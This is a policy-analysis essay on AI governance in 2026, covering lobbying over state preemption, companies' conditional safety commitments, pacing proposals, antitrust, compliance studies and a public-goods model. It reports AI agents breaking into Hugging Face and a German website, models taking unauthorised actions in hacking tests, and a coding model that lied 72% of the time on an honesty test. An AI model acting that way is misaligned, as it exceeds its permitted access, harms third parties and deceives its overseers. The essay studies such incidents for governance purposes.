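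Money spent against AI regulation probably achieves more than money spent for it. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate. Supporters of a law have to win over the House, the Senate and the president, while opponents can stop it at any one of them.

### The capture objection

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public. According to NDTV, critics close to the White House accuse AI companies of lobbying for rules that will protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. This is Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs applied to AI.

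OpenAI replies that the rules it proposes would cover only the "handful" of well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems. Start-ups, small developers and researchers would be exempt, and Lehane says that safety policy should not be used to restrict open models. He adds that the leading laboratories now largely write their own rules, so public standards would reduce their power.

For start-ups, this is a good answer. A company that wanted to burden small rivals with audit costs would not ask Congress to exempt them, and it would want the rules to cover the free open models that undercut it on price. The answer is weaker for rivals near the frontier. An exemption that ends when a developer catches up could make catching up more expensive, and the costs would weigh most on the poorest of the few companies covered. But companies near the frontier are also the ones whose models are most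 likely to be dangerous, so a sensible regulator would probably draw the line in much the same place.

Other critics say the rules would ask too little of the leading companies. OpenAI already has to follow California's law, so a federal version would add little to its costs, and preemption would remove the risk of stricter state laws later. The CAISI tests would be a new burden but could not stop a release. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the blueprint as a serious starting point in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, but warned that fines in the millions would not deter companies of this size. He also warned that the state laws are already compromises and Congress would water them down again, and that a federal government that dislikes the rules might not enforce them, while preemption would keep the states from stepping in.

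The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if both parts passed together, the state rules would disappear before the federal ones worked. Congress could override state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests and certify outside assessors. OpenAI's text partly guards against this by calling for preemption with the federal framework "in place", though lobbyists would probably fight over whether that means passed or working.

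The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, argues for a single federal AI law partly because conflicting state rules hurt small firms most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave the example of laws that require age checks while restricting the personal data needed to make them. The group's estimate that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 is weaker support. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, on the group's own assumptions. The group also opposed Connecticut's AI bill in committee and then asked the governor to veto it.

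### Telling conviction from deferral

Outsiders cannot see a company's motives, but they can see whether it supports particular bills that would impose costs on it, and whether it takes safety measures before the law requires them.

A company's support for a bill is evidence that it wants regulation only if the bill has some chance of passing and requires more than the company already does. A company that fears AI may still oppose a bill it thinks is badly written, but it should then name a version it would accept and back that version when it comes up. Anthropic does fairly well by these standards. It endorsed SB 53 while the bill was pending, and it has proposed giving the government power to block Anthropic's models. Its critics can answer that it already published most of what SB 53 requires and that its business depends on a reputation for safety. Google and Meta have opposed more bills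 than they have supported, though Meta at least has not made a show of asking for strict rules.

OpenAI set out its version of the one-law motive, the wish for a single national law in place of state laws, in June 2026, and Congress may soon test it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the main House bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. That would give OpenAI most of the federal duties it says it wants, but much less of the protection from state laws that it has sought since 2025. If the company backs the bill anyway, the one-law motive can't be the main explanation. If it doesn't, it was largely seeking relief from state laws when it called for national rules.

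A company that believes in the danger may still be unable to slow down alone, so the fairer test of what it does before regulation arrives is whether it takes precautions that don't put it behind its rivals. OpenAI tightened its monitoring when it released its Astra model, which counts in its favour. In September it also called for a law requiring companies to give prompt written notice to anyone whose systems their models break into. Yet its officials had kept quiet for weeks after its agents took over a German website that spring, though they could have told the site's owner without a law or their rivals' agreement.

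## When do companies tie their own safety rules to what others do?

Delaying a model can put a company behind its rivals. In response, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all included conditional commitments in their published safety frameworks. These are promises that hold only if rivals or governments also act. The companies differ in what has to happen before they may do less.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

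Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), summarizes the original promise as "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic called its commitments "if-then", and the conditions were almost entirely about its own models. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place before continuing. The main exception was a footnote added in October 2024, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same danger point without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

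On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and has the same structure. Anthropic attributes the February change to "a collective action problem", in effect free-riding among developers. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the careless developers would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

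Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

The two lists differ more for some dangers than for others. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard by itself. The gap is much wider for models that could replace all of its researchers at no more than five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong case that not even a leading state could cause a catastrophe by stealing it. Its own plan is to fund ambitious security research, log and analyse its critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish reports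 that outsiders review. Anthropic could do all of this without achieving the result it recommends, because a hostile government could still be able to steal the model.

Anthropic has made pausing development optional. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April, after readers asked for clearer wording, Anthropic (2026) added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Any company has that freedom, with or without a policy. In an appendix, Anthropic lists "competitor-contingent commitments", under which it aims to follow the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

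In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also wrote that "government action on AI safety has moved slowly" and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. In 2023 it had hoped that by the time its models needed protection from hostile states, governments would see the danger and help. It gave two other reasons. First, its tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not claim that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Second, no company could put some safeguards in place alone. RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, had described the highest level of security for model files as "currently not possible".

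Anthropic's policy change is probably the clearest case of mutual deferral in a company's own words. The company had counted on governments to act, and when they didn't, it promised less. The difficulty of building the safeguards doesn't fully explain the change, because the old policy required Anthropic to stop if it couldn't build them, which it could do without help. It dropped that requirement because it thought stopping alone would be costly and might do harm, so the case for the new policy depends on whether that is true.

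### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has actually changed, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

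The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser condition. The company wrote that its measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations offered similar protection, and that its own adoption of them "may depend on" whether others across the field adopted similar ones. It did not specify what event would release it from the measures or how many others would have to adopt similar ones.

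OpenAI's safeguards stay in force until a rival does something specific, which outsiders could often check. Anthropic's higher standard applies only once the company is confident that its rivals are complying, so it doesn't apply if the evidence is missing or disputed. Google DeepMind left itself the most discretion, since it could cite almost any gap in the industry.

OpenAI's version still has a weakness. Suppose two careful companies have the same clause, and their safeguards score 8 out of 10 on an invented scale. A third company then releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 3. Both careful companies can now drop to 4 and remain more protective than the third. Each can also argue that it adds little to the overall risk, because the dangerous model is already out. One careless release could therefore weaken protection at every company with such a clause, without any of them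 breaking a promise.

### Does a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic's argument starts from the claim that the danger to society depends on all developers together, and especially on the least careful. This is convincing for deliberate misuse. A criminal who wants help with a weapon will go to whichever capable model refuses least, so strict filters at one company achieve little if another sells the same abilities without them. The claim is less convincing for accidents. Better containment at OpenAI would probably have prevented its agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July, whatever its rivals were doing.

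Anthropic then assumes that a company that pauses alone will lose its lead, and it would certainly lose some of it. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, a newsletter sharply critical of the company, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos for about four months. Yet in September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as "currently winning that AI race". One case can't show how much ground a company would lose in a longer pause, but it suggests that a company with a lead can delay for some months and still be ahead.

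The argument also requires that the world be worse off when the careful company falls behind, which is its weakest point. Anthropic says responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research and benefit the public. But any developer can believe this about itself, and a company is a poor judge of whether the world needs it in the lead. Amodei himself thinks good practices spread through a "race to the top", as competitors copy them to attract recruits and customers. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that this works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. If so, a company that paused and slipped to second place would keep some of its influence.

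Even if a lone pause does harm, a company need not promise less. It could keep the pause as its default, list the circumstances in which it would resume development, and let an outsider judge whether they had arisen. Anthropic's old policy, with its footnote about rivals, was fairly close to this, except that Anthropic itself judged whether the circumstances had arisen.

A better reason for making some safeguards conditional is that cooperation makes them cheaper. How well a developer has to guard its models depends on who might steal them. Anthropic notes that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats. A company outside such a regime has to defend against competitors as well as spies and criminals, so it can reasonably promise more if others join.

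### Objections to conditional promises

Anthropic withdrew a promise that others had relied on. In its February announcement, it took credit for encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, and for helping inform state laws and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic and other companies also promised at Seoul not to go ahead with a model whose risks they couldn't contain. That promise is weaker if a company can raise its risk limit whenever a rival misbehaves.

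Anthropic says in its defence that it was open about the change and made it before reaching the thresholds where the old promise would have been hardest to keep. It could have kept the old wording and defined easily met safeguards for its higher levels, but it says this would have undermined the policy's intent. That is a fair point, since quietly weakening the policy would have been worse. Still, governments now know that a company can rewrite such a promise when it becomes hard to keep, and they should give less weight to the next one.

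A company's claim that others aren't doing their part is also almost impossible to disprove, because there will nearly always be a developer somewhere, perhaps in China, with weaker safeguards. An earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, and Tech Trenches said it "never has to be kept". A company could address this problem by naming the rivals that count and the evidence it would accept. Anthropic partly does this by saying that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers have to make a case for the safety of their systems and whether the case is good enough, but no such body yet has power over all developers.

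Companies' conditions can also depend on one another. Suppose three companies each promise to adopt a costly safeguard once the other two have. They all keep their promises if all three adopt it, but also if none does, because then nobody's condition has been met. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which the outcome depends on what the players expect of one another. The promises alone can't move the companies from no adoption to full adoption, so someone has to go first, or a government has to move them all together.

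### The staff letter and Amodei's offer

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports that the signers included Amodei, chief scientists and company founders. Critics objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. The objection is unfair to ordinary engineers, who can't slow their own company, let alone its competitors. Amodei, however, could order a slowdown at Anthropic, so it was fair to ask what he would do before the government answered.

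He gave a partial answer on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that the Hugging Face attack might have been catastrophic with more capable agents. By pacing he meant slowing improvement enough for safety work to keep up, without halting it. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company would take in a team of outside evaluators with "employee-like access", who would check its safety practices and report incidents.
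- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and alone, and Amodei called on governments to make other companies do the same. The other two steps depended on what rivals and governments did.

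Altman agreed the same day that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk posted "Dario is right" but made no such promise. He later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public.

Amodei's offer was easy to match because it was specific and did not depend on anyone else. Altman could see what Anthropic had promised and make the same promise in a sentence. If Amodei had said that Anthropic would admit evaluators once OpenAI did, Altman could have replied that OpenAI would admit them once Anthropic did. The evaluators also make later conditional promises easier to apply, because a company that promises to slow down only if its rivals do needs a way to check whether they have.

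The exchange doesn't show that companies will match steps that require larger sacrifices. Letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up months of progress, and after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI had its own reasons to accept them. Anthropic agreed in October to assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Rivals may also distrust the evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, and points to personal ties between Anthropic and one of METR's funders.

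In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Until there is such a law, Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days. He said it might lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

The company's unilateral offer is therefore between about a sixth and a quarter of what its chief executive thinks the law should require. Some of this gap is to be expected from a company that fears losing ground. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. Tech Trenches objects that safety research is exempt and that Anthropic itself decides what qualifies. Evaluators with real access could at least check whether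 Anthropic follows its own definition.

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI may become and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a common ceiling a week earlier. One measure he proposed was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that companies test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

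According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's plan doesn't specify where the first limit would fall, who would check it or what would happen to a company that passed it. Until someone fills those gaps, the plan leaves the three companies waiting for one another. Amodei wants public agencies or licensed third parties to be able to block a model's training or release. That plan avoids the problem by relying on Congress, which may not act.

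### The request for antitrust clearance

One reason the companies wait is antitrust risk, which only a government can remove and which led OpenAI to lobby for protection over the summer. The law firm Holland & Knight's guide *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US competition law. Existing protections for joint research cover only part of such a deal. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

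Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law may discourage companies from joint testing and information sharing even when these plainly help. One remedy, set out in Lawfare, is for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research by its effects and not condemn it automatically. This would help with joint testing but do less for an agreed slowdown, because a slowdown mainly delays better models for customers, and a court would have to decide whether the added safety outweighed that delay.

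Critics suspect that the companies want the exemption for other reasons. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel that benefits established companies. Karpf observes that Anthropic is ahead, which supports this argument somewhat, since an agreement that slows everyone equally also protects the leader's position. A narrow exemption could reduce the danger by covering safety tests, incident reports and the timing of training runs, excluding prices and customers, and letting a public agency see and cancel any agreement.

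Antitrust law limits companies less than their requests might suggest. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways for developers to stop work when a model shows dangerous abilities. Each could pause voluntarily under public pressure, they could agree in advance to pause together, they could agree to follow the results of a shared auditor, or the law could require them to pause. Only the second and third options carry antitrust risk, because they rely on agreements between rivals. A company needs no clearance to pause on its own or to obey a law. Companies need the government's help for a joint slowdown, but not to admit evaluators, delay a model or keep the promises they made in 2023.

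## What has each side actually contributed?

The companies' contributions are easier to assess than the governments', because the companies put their promises in writing and several groups of researchers have checked what they did afterward.

### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the 16 signatories had kept the promises they began making in 2023. It broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws and whether it tests its models by attacking them. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked, so leaks and press reports didn't count. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the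 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). The average was 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it signed a year after the first group.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, and the lower figure fits the scores they list for individual companies.

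Those zeros don't prove carelessness. Companies have strong reasons of their own to guard their weights, because a thief would get an expensive product for free. They also have reasons to keep quiet about how they guard them, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, promised to publish anything. Some of the eleven had little to protect, since several mostly used other companies' models and Meta was giving away the weights of its main model at the time.

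High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but many of them passed automatically because they made no models that generate either. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation there.

The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had reason to do that anyway to attract customers. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better. If so, each score partly measures what the company was doing before the White House asked.

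Sharing non-public information with the government is a closer test of free-riding, because it wins no customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had done so, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. The other 14 may have shared information privately, but none had published evidence of it.

### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each signatory had to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the 16 original signatories had missed at least one part of the pledge. It gave six companies an F, and its best grade was a B- for Anthropic.

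A looser count is more favorable to the companies. METR (2025) listed twelve published frameworks in March 2025, including some from companies that had signed after the summit. Only three of these were in its August 2024 comparison, so nine were added in about seven months. The deadline therefore seems to have prompted the companies that were willing to meet it. Some of the frameworks had little content. According to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI met the deadline with a draft made up largely of placeholders and published a fuller version six months late.

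Publishing then stopped, and in December 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still counted twelve frameworks, although there were by then 20 signatories. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower, and the other six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi.

### What the frameworks promise

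Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. The criteria are deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young industry. They work at the risk-management group SaferAI and disclose that it helped write the third-placed framework, from the Emirati company G42.

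A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%. The typical framework scored only a third of that. A lack of technical knowledge can't explain the gap, because some company had already promised each of these practices. Cost might explain it, and so might a wish to keep options open. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" for their most important decisions, including whether to pause.

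*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks and found 306 changes that altered what an existing commitment required. Three-quarters of them weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but its threshold for models that speed up AI research became less specific. The earlier version referred to a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace, and the new one mentioned only "historical rates".

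The three-quarters figure excludes new commitments, of which Zhu found 173. Counting those, slightly under half of all the changes weakened the frameworks. A new commitment may matter less than the one a company dropped, and a third of the additions came from a single revision by Meta. But companies have been adding promises while loosening others, which doesn't support the claim that the frameworks are just shrinking.

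The companies were more open about strengthening commitments than about weakening them. Their published accounts of revisions left out 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones. General remarks such as "we made safeguards less prescriptive" don't count as disclosure in these figures. If they did, the accounts would have left out 30% of all changes instead of 64%. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the classification, including for Anthropic's own framework, and Zhu, who designed the scheme, settled the disputed cases. No one else has independently checked the classifications.

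### How well companies keep to them

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they promise. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in July 2026 on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey of the companies:

| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud | D- |
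| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

No company got better than a D+ for its plans to keep much more capable AI under control. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. These grades are expert opinions, and at least one of the reviewers runs a group that campaigns on AI policy. The reviewers considered evidence only up to 3 June, before the companies made their costliest decisions of the year.

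Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative. This would happen if governments and companies each left safety to the other, but also if companies were competing with one another without considering governments at all. Safety grades don't distinguish between these causes.

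Gallagher describes cases in which companies appeared to break or stretch their own rules. xAI said in its framework that it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week after publishing the framework, it released a coding model that lied 72% of the time, saying that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026 OpenAI classified a model as "High" risk for hacking but did not clearly apply all the safeguards that its framework attached to that level. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that the extra safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Outside critics thought the wording was clear.

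Both explanations could be honest. But in each case the company wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided whether it had complied, so outsiders could not settle the matter before the model went on sale. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to this pressure, but a strict promise with no outside judge can still make a company's own tests less trustworthy.

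### What companies gave up in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the companies had mostly contributed staff hours and computing power. That summer OpenAI gave up time, which was more valuable.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It also paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that smaller-scale work had resumed under stricter controls, while the largest planned runs stayed on hold. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the big run on 28 August, after meeting new security requirements. It has written that its higher standards came at "great cost and delays to frontier research".

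Astra's hacking ability caused a separate delay. On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, so the company was responding to its test results. The framework worked as intended, though the attack three weeks earlier must have made the framework much harder to ignore.

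OpenAI stopped some training again in September and shelved the planned release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also halted some of its evaluations and training. Each of these steps followed an incident.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic thought it needed no pause on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own report. For a while, OpenAI was holding back while its closest rival was not. This counts against the idea that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. It is weaker evidence of generosity, because OpenAI had good selfish reasons to stop. Its agents had attacked another company, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits, lost customers or a hostile law.

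Anthropic's four-month delay in releasing Mythos is better evidence that a company will give up an advantage to protect other people. The delay began before the summer's incidents came to light, and Amodei says Anthropic lost a good part of its lead as a result. But Anthropic too had something to gain, since a model known for helping criminals would have been bad for its business.

### What governments put in

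Three public bodies do most of the direct work with the leading developers: Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI in the United States and the EU's AI Office. They differ most in what they can compel developers to do.

The British government set up its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It can test models, but no law on frontier AI backs it, so developers take part voluntarily and could withdraw. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in its hacking tests, most of which came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two of which involved an OpenAI model. These results show that the institute has real access, and by publishing findings this awkward for both companies, it does more than endorse them.

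In the United States, federal powers shrank when Trump ended compulsory reporting of safety tests. The AI Safety Institute, which had signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, became CAISI in 2025. Access still depends on the companies' agreement, as does the 30-day review in Trump's June 2026 order. When OpenAI decided to delay Astra, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay.

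CAISI may not be ready for a larger role either. OpenAI's blueprint would have made CAISI's tests compulsory only once the center had enough staff and skill, which implies that it lacked them in June 2026.

The EU has gone furthest in turning promises into legal duties. Its AI Act imposes them on developers whose general-purpose models pose the most serious risks. Signatories of its code of practice must review their safety frameworks at least once a year and send the AI Office every update within five business days, with an explanation of what changed. Zhu points out that the office therefore already has what it needs to work out how often companies weaken their commitments without mentioning it.

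Having the documents falls far short of checking what happens inside a laboratory. Despite the EU's rules, Europe's leading developer, the French company Mistral, also came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, and the reviewers were still urging it to publish a full framework 16 months after the Seoul deadline.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and justify any important change within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual sales in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion, or about $1 million every half hour.

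Anthropic's response to SB 53 shows how little a law can add when companies write the rules it enforces. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document, which Gallagher describes as "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy. California could then punish the company for breaking the compliance document but not the voluntary policy. Early evidence on disclosure also shows no sign of improvement. In Zhu's comparison, companies failed to identify 60% of important changes in three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in five completed afterwards, though the sample is too small for the difference to mean much.

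### The two sides compared

| Who | What they promised | What they did | What it cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 companies, to the White House | Testing, security and openness, from 2023 | Showed publicly that they had met 53% of the test questions on average | Staff and computing time, much of which they might have spent anyway |
| 20 Seoul signatories | A published safety framework | Twelve published one | Little, until a framework requires a delay |
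| OpenAI | To match safeguards to its models' abilities | Paused some training for two weeks and its largest run until 28 August; further steps in the autumn | "Great cost and delays" by its own account |
| Anthropic | To pause if its safeguards fell short, until February 2026 | Dropped that promise; held back Mythos for about four months | Part of its lead, by Amodei's account |
| Britain | Testing, then a law for the most powerful models | Tests models by agreement; has introduced no bill | Public money for the institute |
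| US federal government | Compulsory reporting in 2023, voluntary review in 2026 | Ended the reporting; tests models by agreement | Public money for testing and for its own cyber defences |
| EU | Binding duties for the riskiest general-purpose models | Passed the AI Act; receives frameworks and updates | Officials' time and a long fight with the industry; companies pay to comply |
| California | Published frameworks backed by fines | Passed SB 53 | Enforcement, and a fight over an earlier bill; companies pay to comply |

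The table rules out the crudest version of the hypothesis, in which both sides do nothing and wait. Companies have delayed valuable products, and governments have built testing bodies and passed some laws. Most governments are weakest in the column on how they used their power to compel, while most companies are weakest in the column on cost, since few gave up time or sales before something had gone wrong.

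This evidence cannot show which side contributes more. It includes no staff numbers or budgets for the institutes or the companies' safety teams, and there is no obvious way to compare a month's delay to a model with a statute. It also cannot show why anyone held back. Calling a government or a company a free-rider would require evidence that it did less because the other side was acting.

The timing is ambiguous evidence of free-riding by governments. Trump ended compulsory reporting in January 2025, when most of the company frameworks that might have replaced it did not yet exist, so he can hardly have been relying on them. Seven more companies published frameworks over about the next two months rather than waiting for the state to act first. Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is the only entry that closely fits the hypothesis, because the company named slow government action as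 a reason for promising less.

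## When does leaving safety to the other side produce too little of it?

Economists have modeled how charity donors, military allies and members of a household respond to one another's contributions when all of them benefit from something and each decides how much of it to pay for. These models can't prove that governments and AI companies are free-riding on each other, but they show what free-riding would look like and how much safety would be lost. That loss depends on how the two sides' efforts combine. Government testing might add to a company's own, one of the two might be enough, or neither might be worth much alone.

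### When the efforts add up

The standard model comes from *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986). In it, each person divides an income between private spending and gifts to a public good, taking everyone else's gifts as given. The version below has one company and one state. Its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

Let f be the company's safety effort and s the state's, so that total safety is G = f + s. The payoffs are:

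- Company: 8G − G²/2 − f²/2
- State: 10G − G²/2 − s²/2

Both sides benefit from all of G, whoever supplies it. The G²/2 term makes each further unit of safety worth less than the one before, and the last term makes each further unit of a side's own effort cost more. The state's starting value is higher, at 10 compared with the developer's 8, because a disaster would damage more of what the state cares about.

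One more small unit of safety is worth 8 − G to the company and costs it f. The company adds effort until the two are equal, which gives f = 4 − s/2. The state adds effort until its benefit, 10 − G, equals its cost, s, which gives s = 5 − f/2. Both equations hold only when f = 2 and s = 4, for a total of G = 6. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own effort.

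The company and the state would do better together with a total effort of 7.2. At the equilibrium, the company's last unit of effort costs it 2 and is worth 2 to it, but the company ignores the 4 that the unit is worth to the state. The state likewise ignores what its effort is worth to the company. If they counted both benefits, another unit would be worth 18 − 2G, where G is total effort. The cheapest way to supply the total of 7.2 would be to split the work evenly, at 3.6 units each.

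The company would not accept that split without compensation. Moving to 7.2 raises the combined payoff from 62 to 64.8, but the state's payoff rises from 34 to 39.6 while the company's falls from 28 to 25.2. The company would want something worth at least 2.8 in return, and the state could give up to 5.6 without ending up worse off. OpenAI's 2025 offer of voluntary federal testing in exchange for protection from state laws was a trade of this kind.

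Even a perfect deal between the company and the state may leave most of the problem unsolved. Suppose each unit of safety is also worth 9 to people outside both. The best total for everyone is then 10.8, which is 4.8 more than the equilibrium of 6. The deal would close only 1.2 of that gap, or a quarter.

### How one side's effort displaces the other's

The state's rule, s = 5 − f/2, also shows crowding out. If public pressure pushed the company from 2 units to 3, the state would cut its own effort from 4 to 3.5, so total safety would rise by only half a unit. The state cuts only half a unit under the assumption that each additional unit of effort costs a side more than the last. If every unit cost the state the same, it would cut a full unit for each one the company added, and total safety wouldn't change until the state's effort reached zero.

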